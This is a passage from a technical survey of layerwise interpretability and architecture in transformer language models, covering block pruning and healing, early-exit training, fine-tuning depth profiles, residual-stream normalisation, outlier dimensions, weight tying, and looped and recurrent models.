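d(h_ℓ, h_(ℓ+n)) = (1/π) arccos[h_ℓ · h_(ℓ+n) / (‖h_ℓ‖ ‖h_(ℓ+n)‖)],

averaged over many texts. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, are 0.14 apart. The most similar ranges were usually deep in the network but excluded the last block, which changed the direction of the hidden state a great deal. For healing, the researchers used LoRA on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, with the model's own weights compressed to four bits each.

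As blocks were removed, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed fairly steady and then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came after the removal of 45% to 55% of the blocks in Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing raised these scores only modestly and allowed slightly more blocks to be removed before the fall.

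Healing had a much greater effect on next-token loss. Without it, the loss rose sharply towards the level of random guessing at about the same fraction of removed blocks where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily. On Llama 2 70B, it did so until at least 80% of the blocks were removed, although MMLU accuracy collapsed at 40% to 50%. Healing evidently restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text, but not its ability to answer MMLU questions.

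Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, deleting the deepest blocks except the last. Without healing, Llama 2 70B's scores soon fell to near chance, and its loss rose quickly even after small cuts. After healing, the results were close to those from the similarity method. The healed scores alone would not have shown how much the original model depended on these blocks.

The paper presents the similar healed results as strong evidence that healing repairs the join between the remaining blocks and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. The lack of recovery on MMLU supports the claim about knowledge, but repairing the join may involve moving a computation into other blocks. If a researcher deletes block 3 of the toy network, healing only has to make block 2 write its product into dimension 1, but if the researcher deletes block 2 instead, healing has to teach block 3 to multiply. Both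 healed networks could answer perfectly, so their scores wouldn't show which one had needed to rebuild the calculation.

The effect of pruning also depends on the test. Any amount of pruning lowered Llama 2 70B's scores on GSM8K's math problems and HellaSwag's common-sense questions. Its MMLU scores stayed steady through more pruning, even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so long answers alone don't explain the losses on GSM8K. Gromov and colleagues call this initial evidence that deeper blocks matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

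### Models grown from a larger model's first blocks

Sanyal and colleagues also initialized smaller models from part of a trained one, a method they call Inheritune. They copied the embedding, the unembedding and the first half of the blocks, then trained everything for 100,000 steps. If the loss was still higher than the original model's, they added the next two blocks and trained again. The resulting models matched or improved on the full models' loss with 24 blocks instead of 48, 18 instead of 36, and 16 instead of 24.

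The inherited blocks had already trained for 100,000 steps in the larger model, so a new model trained for 100,000 steps is not a fair comparison. The researchers therefore also trained models of the same size from scratch for 200,000 steps. The largest inherited model only matched its counterpart, while the two smaller ones reached a lower loss. For the 18-block model, this suggests that the inherited weights helped beyond the extra steps, although those steps took more compute because the model was larger. The 16-block model needed three rounds, so its oldest blocks had trained for 400,000 steps, and longer training could explain its lower loss.

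*PanGu-π Pro* (2024) also found that a 1-billion-parameter model had lower loss when it inherited its starting weights from a 7-billion-parameter model. The study chose which layers to keep by skipping up to three at a time and measuring how much performance dropped.

Sanyal and colleagues argue that many late blocks contain little worth inheriting. They measured the rank of each attention matrix, the table of weights that sets how much each position draws on each earlier one. They defined rank as the number of components needed to capture 90% of the matrix's squared size. In many late GPT-2 blocks, the rank was close to 1, meaning that most positions drew on earlier ones in nearly the same pattern.

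To test whether such blocks were useful, they trained 4-block models initialized with weights from different parts of a 12-block GPT-2. Weights from blocks 1 to 4 or 5 to 8 helped, but weights from blocks 9 to 12 were about as good as random ones. However, blocks 9 to 12 received token embeddings instead of the processed states they had learned to use, which weakens the result as evidence about the original model. Blocks 5 to 8 faced a similar mismatch and still helped, so the mismatch may not fully explain the result. Even so, blocks 9 to 12 could still be useful in their original position at the end of GPT-2.

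### Training a model to answer early

An ordinary language model's training loss depends only on its final output, so it doesn't directly reward a readable answer at an earlier depth. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) gives an example from the first version of Llama 7B, which has 32 blocks. While the model completed a Python function, the logit lens first showed the token the model eventually output after 23.45 blocks on average. Even a perfect rule for when to stop would therefore have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop appeared only after the last block. The token "range" was the top prediction by layer 7, lost that position between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it.

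*LayerSkip* changes the training in two ways. The first is layer dropout, which skips blocks at random during training. When researchers start from an already trained model, the probability of skipping block ℓ is

p_ℓ = p_max (2^((ℓ−1)/(L−1)) − 1).

The first block is never skipped, the last is skipped with probability p_max, and the probability halfway through is about 41% of p_max. The second change is an early-exit loss,

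J = Σ w_ℓ C_ℓ,

where C_ℓ is the cross-entropy of the logit-lens reading at depth ℓ. The weights w_ℓ add up to 1 and grow roughly with the square of the depth. All depths share the model's one unembedding, which learns to read earlier states while the blocks learn to produce states it can read.

This training made early exits more accurate. A logit-lens curve from such a model shows predictions forming early because the training rewarded that, so it can't be used to tell when an ordinary Llama model forms them. Ablation results may change too, since layer dropout trains the network to work without some of its later blocks.

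Retraining can also affect the final output. Applying the early-exit loss at every depth and every training step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues applied it to only some depths at a time. Early exits were still less accurate than the full model. They therefore used the early blocks to draft several tokens and the remaining blocks to check them, which made generating news summaries up to 2.16 times as fast.

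### Where fine-tuning changes hidden states

Fine-tuning usually updates every block, and earlier studies of BERT found that later layers changed most. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested this pattern with 240 training runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, including two that are not transformers. The training tasks included each model's original task, such as predicting the next token, and contrastive tasks such as SimCSE, which trains a model to give different sentences clearly different vectors.

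For each run, Billa recorded hidden states for 290 fixed inputs at seven depths, before and after fine-tuning. If X and Y are the two sets of states at one depth, centred and scaled to the same overall size, the change is

Δ = min over R of ‖X − YR‖,

where R can be any rotation or reflection. This is called the Procrustes distance. It ignores changes that only rotate the whole set of states, and runs from 0 to √2, or about 1.41. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means that change tends to increase with depth.

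The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs under ordinary training methods, and was generally steeper when the new task was less like the original one. One method gave earlier blocks lower learning rates and another froze the first half of the network, both of which favour a positive slope. But with the same learning rate throughout the network, BERT's distances on its original masked-word task still rose from 0.09 near the input to 0.34 at the output.

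The slope can be positive even when the last states didn't change most. When Billa trained Pythia-160M on SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 near the input, about 1.17 through the middle and 0.57 at the end. The slope was still 0.42, mainly because the first value was so low. How much of the change falls at the end also depends on the measure. In one next-token run on OPT-125M, the last depth accounted for 56% of the total Procrustes distance but nearly all of the change as measured by CKA.

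#### Giving every block the same relative update

Later blocks might change more simply because training makes larger updates to them. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every step so that

‖ΔW_ℓ‖ / ‖W_ℓ‖ = 0.001

for every block, where W_ℓ is the block's weights and ΔW_ℓ their change. The direction of each update stayed the same. The table gives the slopes with standard training and with equal steps. In sequential models, each feed-forward part reads the output of the attention part before it, while in parallel models both parts read the same state.

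| Model | Block design | Original task, standard | Original task, equal steps | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
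| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 | 0.216 | not run |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 | 0.323 | not run |

Across all the tasks on the five smaller models, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for sequential models and 3 of 8 for parallel ones, including one of only 0.018. This difference between block designs doesn't hold in general, because on the original task Pythia's slope rose from zero to 0.265 in the larger model, while OPT's fell.

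The negative SimCSE slopes are hard to interpret. Billa attributes them to the task giving early blocks almost no training signal, so that enlarging their updates mostly adds noise. The distances are consistent with this explanation. In OPT-125M, the distance at a tenth of the depth rose from 0.009 with standard training to 1.19 with equal steps. Because the states had already changed so much near the input, the distance had little room to rise further at later depths.

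The remaining positive slopes could appear even if fine-tuning altered every block's behaviour equally, because changes in earlier blocks' outputs stay in the residual stream and can accumulate. The slopes therefore don't establish that later blocks specialise more. A more direct test would run each fine-tuned block on the original model's hidden states and compare its output with the original block's.

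### Which blocks to train

Engineers often freeze the early blocks and train only the later ones, which saves computation but can reduce accuracy. In *AutoFreeze* (Liu, Agarwal and Venkataraman, 2021), freezing a fixed set of early blocks in the 12-block BERT reduced accuracy at recognising paraphrases from 87% to 76.5%. But the early blocks did settle sooner than the late ones during fine-tuning. Freezing them gradually, as their gradients stopped changing much, made training up to 2.55 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy.

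Billa's profiles were also a poor guide to which blocks need training. In 48 further runs on BERT and Mamba, Billa unfroze blocks one group at a time from the output end to find how many were needed to bring the loss within 5% of full fine-tuning. Mamba needed only its last two blocks for next-token prediction, BERT needed half of its blocks for its original task, and both needed all their blocks for SimCSE. In a separate test on BERT's original task, the loss was 2.440 with trainable additions at the depths that had changed most, 2.305 with additions at randomly chosen depths, and 2.257 with smaller additions at every depth.

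In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend freezing the deep layers and training the shallow ones during continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on a large amount of new text. This is the opposite of the usual practice. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text and tested it on two sets of four-option exam questions. The scores below are for answers chosen using the model's probabilities.

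| Blocks trained | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 25.3% |
| Second half only | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| First half only | 29.6% | 28.4% |

Training the first half produced the highest scores on both tests, and a second scoring method gave the same result. But guessing would score 25%, so two of the three models had learned or retained almost nothing that these tests measure. The comparison also omits the original model's score, so we can't tell whether training the first half added knowledge or only destroyed less of what the model already had.

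The first-half version also reached the lowest training loss, lower even than the version in which all blocks were trainable. Training all the blocks could in principle produce any solution that training half of them can, so the difference must come from the training process. All versions used the same learning rate, which may have suited the half-frozen model better.

Wu and colleagues had predicted this ranking from two layerwise measurements. The logit lens showed the largest relative changes in the final answer's probability in deep layers, and the effects of erasing the prompt's context varied most from block to block in shallow layers. Neither measurement tests how a block responds to training. The study is better evidence that the choice of blocks matters for this small model than that deep blocks should generally stay frozen.

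### Controls for each design

| Experiment | Control | What the control separates |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze early layers and retrain the rest | Copy the frozen layers from a network trained on the same task, and repeat with all layers trainable | missing information from broken co-adaptation |
| Cut a model and retrain what remains | Train a model of the same depth from scratch, with the same data and a separately tuned learning rate | the value of the original weights from what any model of that depth can learn |
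| Prune and heal | Report scores before healing, and give the unpruned model the same extra training | the original model's dependence on a block from what training can replace |
| Start from inherited blocks | Give a model trained from scratch the computation that the inherited blocks had already used | useful starting weights from longer training |
| Train with early exits | Train the same starting model for equally long without the early-exit loss and layer dropout | earlier predictions caused by the method from those caused by more training |
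| Compare hidden states before and after fine-tuning | Run each fine-tuned block on the original hidden states | a block's own change from changes it receives |
| Train some blocks and freeze others | Test the starting model, reverse the choice of blocks, and tune the learning rate for each version | new learning from better preservation of old knowledge |

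## How architecture shapes a layerwise result

Retraining changes what a model's blocks compute, but architecture can change a layerwise curve even when the blocks compute much the same thing, because most measures also depend on how the model combines its blocks' outputs and turns the final state into a prediction.

### The growing residual stream

Suppose the residual stream of a pre-norm model starts with a norm, or length, of 10, and each block adds a vector of norm 10 that is unrelated to the stream's current contents. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so their squared norms add, and after ℓ blocks the stream's norm is 10√(1 + ℓ). *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) derives the same growth for this idealised case. The first block's output is 71% as long as the resulting state (10 against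 14.1), while the fortieth block's is about 16% as long (10 against 64).

The angular distance that Gromov and colleagues used to choose blocks for pruning also falls, from 0.25 across the first block to 0.05 across the fortieth. Direct logit attribution uses the same final scale for every block, so it would give an early and a late block equal credit if both wrote equally far in the direction of the answer. The fall in angular distance alone therefore doesn't show that the late blocks do little.

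Real streams can grow faster than this, because a block's output often points partly in the same direction as the stream. A late block could write larger vectors to keep up, but Figliolia and Millidge describe two obstacles. The block's input is normalised, so it would need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Normalisation also removes information about the stream's norm, which differs from token to token, so the block can match that norm only on average.

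Growth in the residual stream also weakens a block's response to its input. Doubling a hidden state h leaves its normalised copy unchanged, so a small change of fixed size in h then has half the effect on the block's normalised input. The block's derivative is I + ∂F/∂h. Unless the block's weights grow too, ∂F/∂h shrinks as the stream grows, and the derivative approaches the identity.

### The curse of depth

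Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this growth makes later blocks in many models contribute less than early ones. They removed single blocks from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models without further training, and removing a later block often barely changed the MMLU score. BERT-Large, a post-norm model that normalises the stream itself after each addition, showed the opposite pattern.

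BERT also differs from the other models in its training task, and the researchers tested it on a different benchmark. They therefore trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. In the pre-norm model, the late blocks changed the state's direction least, and removing almost any block after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, the early blocks were the ones that could be removed with little harm. *Mix-LN* (2024) had reported the same reversal. This is good evidence that where a model normalises affects which blocks look important, at least in small models.

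The theory is less conclusive. The abstract says the stream's variance grows exponentially with depth, but the paper's lemma shows only that the growth is between linear and exponential. The argument that very deep blocks behave like the identity relies on exponential growth.

As a remedy, Sun, Song and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of block ℓ by 1/√ℓ. In a 130-million-parameter model, the final layer's variance was about 25 with the scaling and as much as 175 without it. Perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model, and removing late blocks did more damage than it did without the scaling.

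If shrinking a late block's input gives the block more influence, the increase must come from how the weights develop in training. If each block's output in the example simply shrank by the same factor as its input, the fortieth output would be only 7% as long as the resulting state, down from 16%.

Han, Costello and Costello (2025), in the company blog post *Beneath the Surface*, found that LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model, and they suggest that it works by limiting the size of attention scores. In their standard model, attention scores in later layers had grown so large that each position attended almost entirely to one other. Normalising the vectors from which attention computes its scores also lowered the loss, and three models with this change ended with nearly the same loss despite other differences in scaling. However, Han et al. did not combine this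 normalisation with LayerNorm Scaling, so their conclusion that the scaling is an indirect version of the same fix remains untested.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found that LayerNorm Scaling did not increase the use of later blocks. They trained 360-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens and 1.7-billion-parameter models on 400 billion, far more than most of the original LayerNorm Scaling experiments used. At the larger size, the scaling left the loss almost unchanged (1.97 compared with 1.96), and tuned-lens readings agreed with the final output at an earlier layer than in the standard model. The scaling may help most early in training, or its benefit may depend on other settings.

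### Normalising elsewhere

*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared three placements of normalisation in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. In the table, F is an attention or feed-forward sublayer and N is a normalisation.

| Design | State after each part | Variance across depth in trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | N(h + F(h)) | roughly constant |
| Pre-norm | h + F(N(h)) | grows roughly exponentially |
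| Peri-norm | h + N(F(N(h))) | grows roughly linearly |

With pre-norm, variance grew only linearly with depth at the start of training, so the exponential pattern is learned. Peri-norm, which Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use in some form, normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. A learned scale on that output adjusts how much each sublayer adds.

Post-norm would make the curve in the example flat. Each addition would again produce a state of norm 14.1, which normalisation would shrink back to 10, so every block's output would be 71% as long as the state it helped to form. Each normalisation would also shrink everything written earlier by a factor of √2. After 40 blocks, the original embedding would have about a millionth of its initial length, whereas in the pre-norm stream it would keep its full length. Real blocks can counteract this by writing smaller vectors or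 by writing needed information again. Even so, the simple sum behind direct logit attribution would hold only if the calculation included each rescaling.

A flatter curve doesn't necessarily mean a better model. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes an attempt to flatten the early part of a pre-norm model's curve by raising the initial size of the stream from about 2 to 45. Perplexity rose by 0.4. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which tested models with up to 512 layers, post-norm training failed at 192 layers and above, and peri-norm and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. These problems occurred even with the best learning rate for each method. Ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers but got worse at 512.

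### Outlier dimensions

A few dimensions of the hidden state can have values far larger than the rest. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), pre-norm makes this possible because a block's output depends much more on the hidden state's direction than on its size, so one value can grow very large without greatly changing the next block's output.

Such a dimension can dominate a similarity measure. Two states with 1,000 unrelated entries of +1 or −1 have a cosine similarity of about 0, but adding one entry that equals 100 in both raises it to 0.91. If a block replaced all 1,000 ordinary entries with unrelated ones, the angular distance between its input and output would be only 0.14, compared with 0.5 without the outlier, so the block would look like a good candidate for pruning.

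*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, tokens at the first position of different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 and 0.564 at other positions. The outlier dimensions responded strongly to the first position and to full stops, so similarity scores partly measured position and punctuation rather than meaning.

Subtracting the average state before comparing states helps when the large values hardly vary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that such values can dominate the norm while adding little variance. But if a value is large only at the first position, a sample that mixes first and later positions will still vary greatly along that dimension. This may be why a pair of dimensions could dominate the covariance comparison in Pythia-12B.

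Outliers also affect readouts through the final normalisation. In the example, the extra entry raises the root mean square from 1 to 3.3, so the normalisation shrinks every other entry by a factor of 3.3. If the unembedding ignores the outlier, a score difference of 4 between two tokens shrinks to 1.2, and the leading token's probability falls from 98% to 77%. A later block that removed the outlier would raise that probability back to 98% without adding any evidence for the token.

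In the last layer, however, outlier dimensions can be part of the prediction. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found that they favour common words through the unembedding, and that the other dimensions can outweigh them when a different word is needed. Most of the last-layer outliers in Pythia-12B were not outliers in earlier layers. Deleting the same dimensions at every layer would therefore remove a distraction in some layers but dimensions the model uses in others.

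### Shared input and output embeddings

Some models use one matrix both to look up the input embeddings and to score the output tokens, which is called weight tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among models that do this, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among those that don't.

When the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, the logit lens at depth 0 compares the input token's embedding with every token's embedding, including its own, so the input token tends to rank first. Untied matrices can instead encode which tokens usually follow the input. A tied model may appear to retain its input through more layers partly because the lens favours the input token.

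Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, saw this difference between two kinds of recurrent language model. At early layers, logit-lens readings had much higher perplexity in Mamba, which ties its matrices, than in RWKV, which doesn't. At late layers, the perplexities were similar. In an example from a small Mamba model, even the tuned lens returned the input tokens in the earliest layers. The effect of tying can fade sooner, as in GPT-2, which also ties its matrices but whose readings moved away from the input after the first block.

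Weight tying can affect the computation as well as the readout. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that the shared matrix resembles a comparable untied model's unembedding more than its input embedding, because training signals from the output dominate early in training. Tuned lenses indicated that the early blocks contributed less effectively as a result. Strengthening the signals from the input reduced the matrix's bias towards the output, which supports this explanation. A poor reading from an early layer of a tied model can therefore reflect both an unsuitable readout and less useful early blocks.

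### Direct routes to the output

In an ordinary transformer, only later blocks can remove what an early block has written. An October 2025 experiment gave a model a more direct way to do so. The experimenter, snimu (Sebastian Nicolas Müller), was working on modded-nanogpt, a public competition to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. snimu added a connection from layer 11 to the output, so that the unembedding receives

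a N(h_15) + b N(h_11),

where h_15 and h_11 are the states after those layers, and a and b are learned numbers that start at 1 and 0. Over 22 runs, they ended at averages of 0.802 and −0.279, and they followed nearly the same path each time. The model was subtracting the state after layer 11 from its final state. It reached the target loss of 2.92 in 5,550 training steps instead of 5,590. The gain is small, but it was consistent across runs, and another participant, Larry Dial, reproduced the method on a smaller model.

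The amount the subtraction removes depends on how much the stream grows after layer 11. If the final state contains h_11 unchanged and is 2.9 times as large as h_11, the two terms cancel almost all of the earlier content. If the final state is only twice as large, they remove about 70% of that content. snimu did not report these sizes.

The connection also complicates the logit lens. Switching off the layers after 11 would make both states equal, so the output step would receive 0.523 N(h_11). This would rank tokens in the same order as the usual lens but give less confident probabilities. In the full model, part of what the lens decodes at layer 11 never reaches the output directly. Direct logit attribution would have to include the negative term, which could reduce an early block's contribution to zero or reverse its sign.

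#### The backout hypothesis

Dial suggested an explanation, which snimu calls the backout hypothesis. A block mainly supplies context for the next block, but its output also stays in the stream and directly affects the prediction. An output that helps later blocks may be a poor prediction. If the model can subtract that output before making its prediction, the block can supply context without its output also having to predict well.

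snimu tested this with several variations, mostly averaged over five runs. The first kept the connection but stopped the training signal from passing back through it to layer 11. The model then did slightly worse than one with no connection at all. This could mean that layer 11 has to learn that the model will subtract its output, as the hypothesis implies. It could also mean that layer 11 uses the connection to make predictions and needs the signal to learn how, which would contradict the hypothesis. snimu could not decide which was more plausible.

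Other variations passed layer 11's output through a function before adding it. ReLU discards negative numbers, so a weighted sum could no longer subtract the original vector, and the loss was higher than without the connection. Tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1 but keeps their signs, which allows approximate subtraction, and the loss was about the same as without the connection. Adding a trained linear layer after the ReLU lowered the loss only to about that level, despite the extra parameters.

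snimu concludes that the hypothesis is very likely true. The tests do suggest that the benefit depends on access to the original vector, and that a second representation at the output is not enough. They are weaker evidence about what layer 11 does, because none of them measures whether its output becomes less like a prediction. Training an output head at layer 11, with and without the connection, would test that more directly.

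#### Other skip connections

The model already had other shortcuts, which add the states after layers 2, 4 and 6 to the stream at layers 11, 10 and 9 respectively. In an earlier analysis of a single training run, snimu found that the weights on these shortcuts ended at about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting the output of layer 11 therefore also subtracts content from much earlier layers, which may be why layer 11 worked best.

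The model also mixes the original embeddings back into the stream at every layer. By the end of that run, the embeddings made up almost 80% of the mixture entering the last layer, measured by the learned weights. In such a model, it would be unsurprising if a reading from a late layer resembled the input.

When snimu connected several layers to the output at once, most of their weights were negative on average, but layer 11's was positive, which complicates the simple account of that layer. The last few layers, which snimu had thought might make the prediction, had strongly negative weights. The sign of a weight therefore depends on which other routes are available, and doesn't by itself show whether a layer supplies context or makes predictions.

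### Recurrent and hybrid models

Mamba and RWKV replace ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory, called a state, that each block updates at each token. They still have a pre-norm residual stream, so the lens formulas apply without change. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on three Mamba models and one RWKV model. As in transformers, the tuned lens's perplexity fell steadily with depth and was lower than the logit lens's.

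These models also carry information forward in their recurrent states, so a lens on the residual stream can miss what a block is keeping for a later token. Paulo and colleagues could steer the models by adding vectors to these states, and combining this with ordinary steering had a slightly larger effect than either alone. Information in a recurrent state is also harder to trace to its source. In a transformer, a researcher can block attention to one earlier position, but a recurrent state combines all the earlier tokens in one memory. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, work on transformers hasn't addressed how recurrent states store information or how to trace causes through their updates.

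Hybrid models combine recurrent blocks with attention blocks. If only the attention blocks can look up an exact earlier word, a loss curve for a copying task might drop at those blocks and stay flat between them. The curve's shape would then reflect the order of block types, so researchers should mark the types on the plot and compare blocks of the same type. Paulo and colleagues left out a hybrid, StripedHyena 7B, because its attention blocks put it outside their definition of a recurrent model, so their results don't show how well lenses work on hybrids.

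### Models that repeat their blocks

Depth-recurrent, or looped, transformers apply the same blocks several times to each token. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, has two opening blocks, a core of four blocks that it repeats, and two closing blocks called the coda. When the core runs 16 times, a token passes through 68 blocks.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) read Huginn's states on simple arithmetic questions with the logit lens and with the coda lens, which runs the model's two closing blocks before the unembedding. Neither lens gave a smooth curve. In every repetition of the core blocks, the logit lens ranked the model's eventual answer high after most blocks but much lower after the fourth. The coda lens ranked it high after the fourth block and low after most of the others.

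The two lenses could decode the same state into completely different tokens. After the fourth core block of one repetition, the logit lens returned words such as "friendships" and "igne", while the coda lens returned digits. After the first core block of a repetition, the logit lens returned mostly digits and the coda lens returned words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block's output differs because it has to work as input to both the next repetition and the coda. Plotting only every fourth state would give a much smoother curve, but its shape would depend on which of the four blocks the researcher chose.

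One study looked for signs that Huginn calculates intermediate results before final answers, using the most readable block for each lens. It found little evidence of this. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the final answer ranked above the intermediate result from the early repetitions, though for most questions the intermediate result briefly ranked higher around the sixth. The test covered only easy problems, and a lens might miss an intermediate result that Huginn stores in another form.

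Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared Huginn with Ouro-2.6B, which runs its whole stack of 48 blocks four times. Ouro's training applies the unembedding at the end of every loop, and its states are easiest to read there. After 144 of the 192 block applications, at the end of the third loop, the logit lens prediction differed from the final output by 0.1 nats. After 191, one block before the end, it differed by 0.8 nats. Training had made the state readable at the first point and not the second, so the larger difference doesn't mean that the model lost its answer in the last loop.

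The Jacobian lens had a similar problem. When Wang and Reid calculated its map to Ouro's final state, the lens returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. With a separate map to the end of each loop, relevant concepts appeared from the second loop on. In Huginn, maps worked over only about two repetitions.

One of their tests used a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Ouro represented Italy in both the second and third loops, but the Jacobian map from one loop to the other did not preserve the concept. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its results into a form that the unembedding can decode, and that the next loop rebuilds the concepts from that form. A flat stretch in a lens curve can therefore come from a map that fails at a loop boundary, even when both loops contain the information.

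### Redesigning the residual connection

Some recent designs change how the stream combines its blocks' outputs. The norm-agnostic network of Figliolia and Millidge stores the stream's direction and size separately. It removes the part of each block's output that points along the stream, rescales the rest to the same length as the direction vector u, and calls the result v. The new direction is

(u + c v) / √(1 + c²),

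where c depends on a learned scale for the block and on the current state. The stored size grows by a factor of √(1 + c²). Each block turns the stream by an angle of arctan(c), however large the stream has become. The learned scales start at 1/√ℓ, which at full strength reproduces the example at the start of this section, with a turn of 45° at the first block and 9° at the fortieth. Training can then change these angles.

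Figliolia and Millidge compared this design with standard models of 18 to 40 layers and equal parameter counts. The design had a lower training loss at every depth, with the largest gain in the deepest model. The total angle through which its residual stream turned grew about linearly with the number of layers, while in the standard models the total began to level off. The loss results are better evidence than the angles that the extra layers became more useful, because the design controls the angles directly.

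A lens also needs adjusting for such a model, because the direction determines how tokens are ranked and the stored size determines how confident the output is. Reading an intermediate direction with the final size instead of the size at that depth gives the same top token, but different probabilities and a different KL divergence.

### Comparing architectures

The clearest comparison changes one design choice and keeps the data, width and number of blocks the same, as in the pair of 130-million-parameter models. Identical training settings can still favour one design. Kim and colleagues found that post-norm models needed lower learning rates than pre-norm ones, so each version should have its own tuned rate.

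Researchers also need several training runs to learn how much a curve can vary within one architecture. Kapl and colleagues trained models that started shallow and grew to 24 layers by copying their middle layers during training. The grown models ended with almost the same loss (1.96 to 1.97) as a model trained at full depth from the start (1.96). But on a task that required tracking variables, the full-depth model's early-exit accuracy was close to its final level by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising until the last layer. A similar difference between two published models might therefore come from their training rather than their architectures.

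The readout has to suit each model, which may mean fitting a separate one for every depth or for every block in a loop. Comparing models also requires a common definition of depth. Ouro runs its 48 distinct blocks four times, for 192 block applications, so "halfway through the model" could mean block 24 or the end of the second loop.

Readings also become less reliable with distance from the state that the lens targets, so Wang and Reid compare models only at matched distances. At 39 blocks from the target, the Jacobian lens on the ordinary 64-block Qwen3.6-27B agreed with the model's top token only 2% of the time, about as rarely as on Ouro at a similar distance. Yet in the riddle test, the Qwen map still carried the concept of Italy over those 39 blocks. Because overall agreement did not reliably show whether a particular concept survived, Wang and Reid also check that changing the state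 along the lens's directions has the predicted effect on the output.

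## Whether later blocks do new work or refine earlier guesses

Adding blocks tends to improve a language model. Csordás, Manning and Potts report in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that among 132 open models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones generally scored higher, even after controlling for other measures of size. Yet researchers can often delete or reorder many of a model's later blocks without hurting its performance much, so it is unclear what the extra blocks contribute.

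### Four accounts of the later blocks

On the refinement account, a model forms a rough prediction partway through, and each later block adjusts it slightly. If so, lens readings should move steadily toward the final output, and late blocks should mostly strengthen what the residual stream already contains.

Lad and colleagues propose a series of stages, which implies more abrupt changes. Blocks on either side of a stage boundary should do different kinds of work, and the boundaries should fall at similar relative depths in different models.

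Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most middle blocks make noisy estimates of the same overall change, and that adding blocks helps because their errors partly cancel. If this ensemble averaging occurs, the part of the loss due to limited depth should be roughly proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of blocks.

Csordás and colleagues argue that models underuse their depth because later blocks mostly don't build on earlier results. If so, a model should use no more blocks on hard problems than on easy ones, and a deeper model should do the same work as a shallower one in smaller steps.

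The accounts overlap, because a model could pass through several stages and average over similar blocks within each. Csordás and colleagues also describe the second half of the network as refining a prediction. The accounts disagree about composition, in which each block builds on what earlier blocks computed, as in the toy network that multiplies two bits.

### The second half of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-block model from 2024, usually on ten GSM8K problems. They first measured how large each block's output was relative to the residual stream, ‖F_ℓ‖/‖h_(ℓ−1)‖. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few blocks. The residual stream of a pre-norm model grows with depth, which explains some decline but not such a sudden drop.

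The direction of the outputs changed at about the same depth. Through most of the first half, they pointed partly against the residual stream, which the researchers interpret as erasing features. In the second half, they pointed partly along it, which suggests strengthening existing features. However, if a block erased one feature and wrote a new one, this measure would detect only the erasure.

A more direct test skipped one block and measured how much each later block's output changed,

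‖F_ℓ − F′_ℓ‖ / ‖F_ℓ‖,

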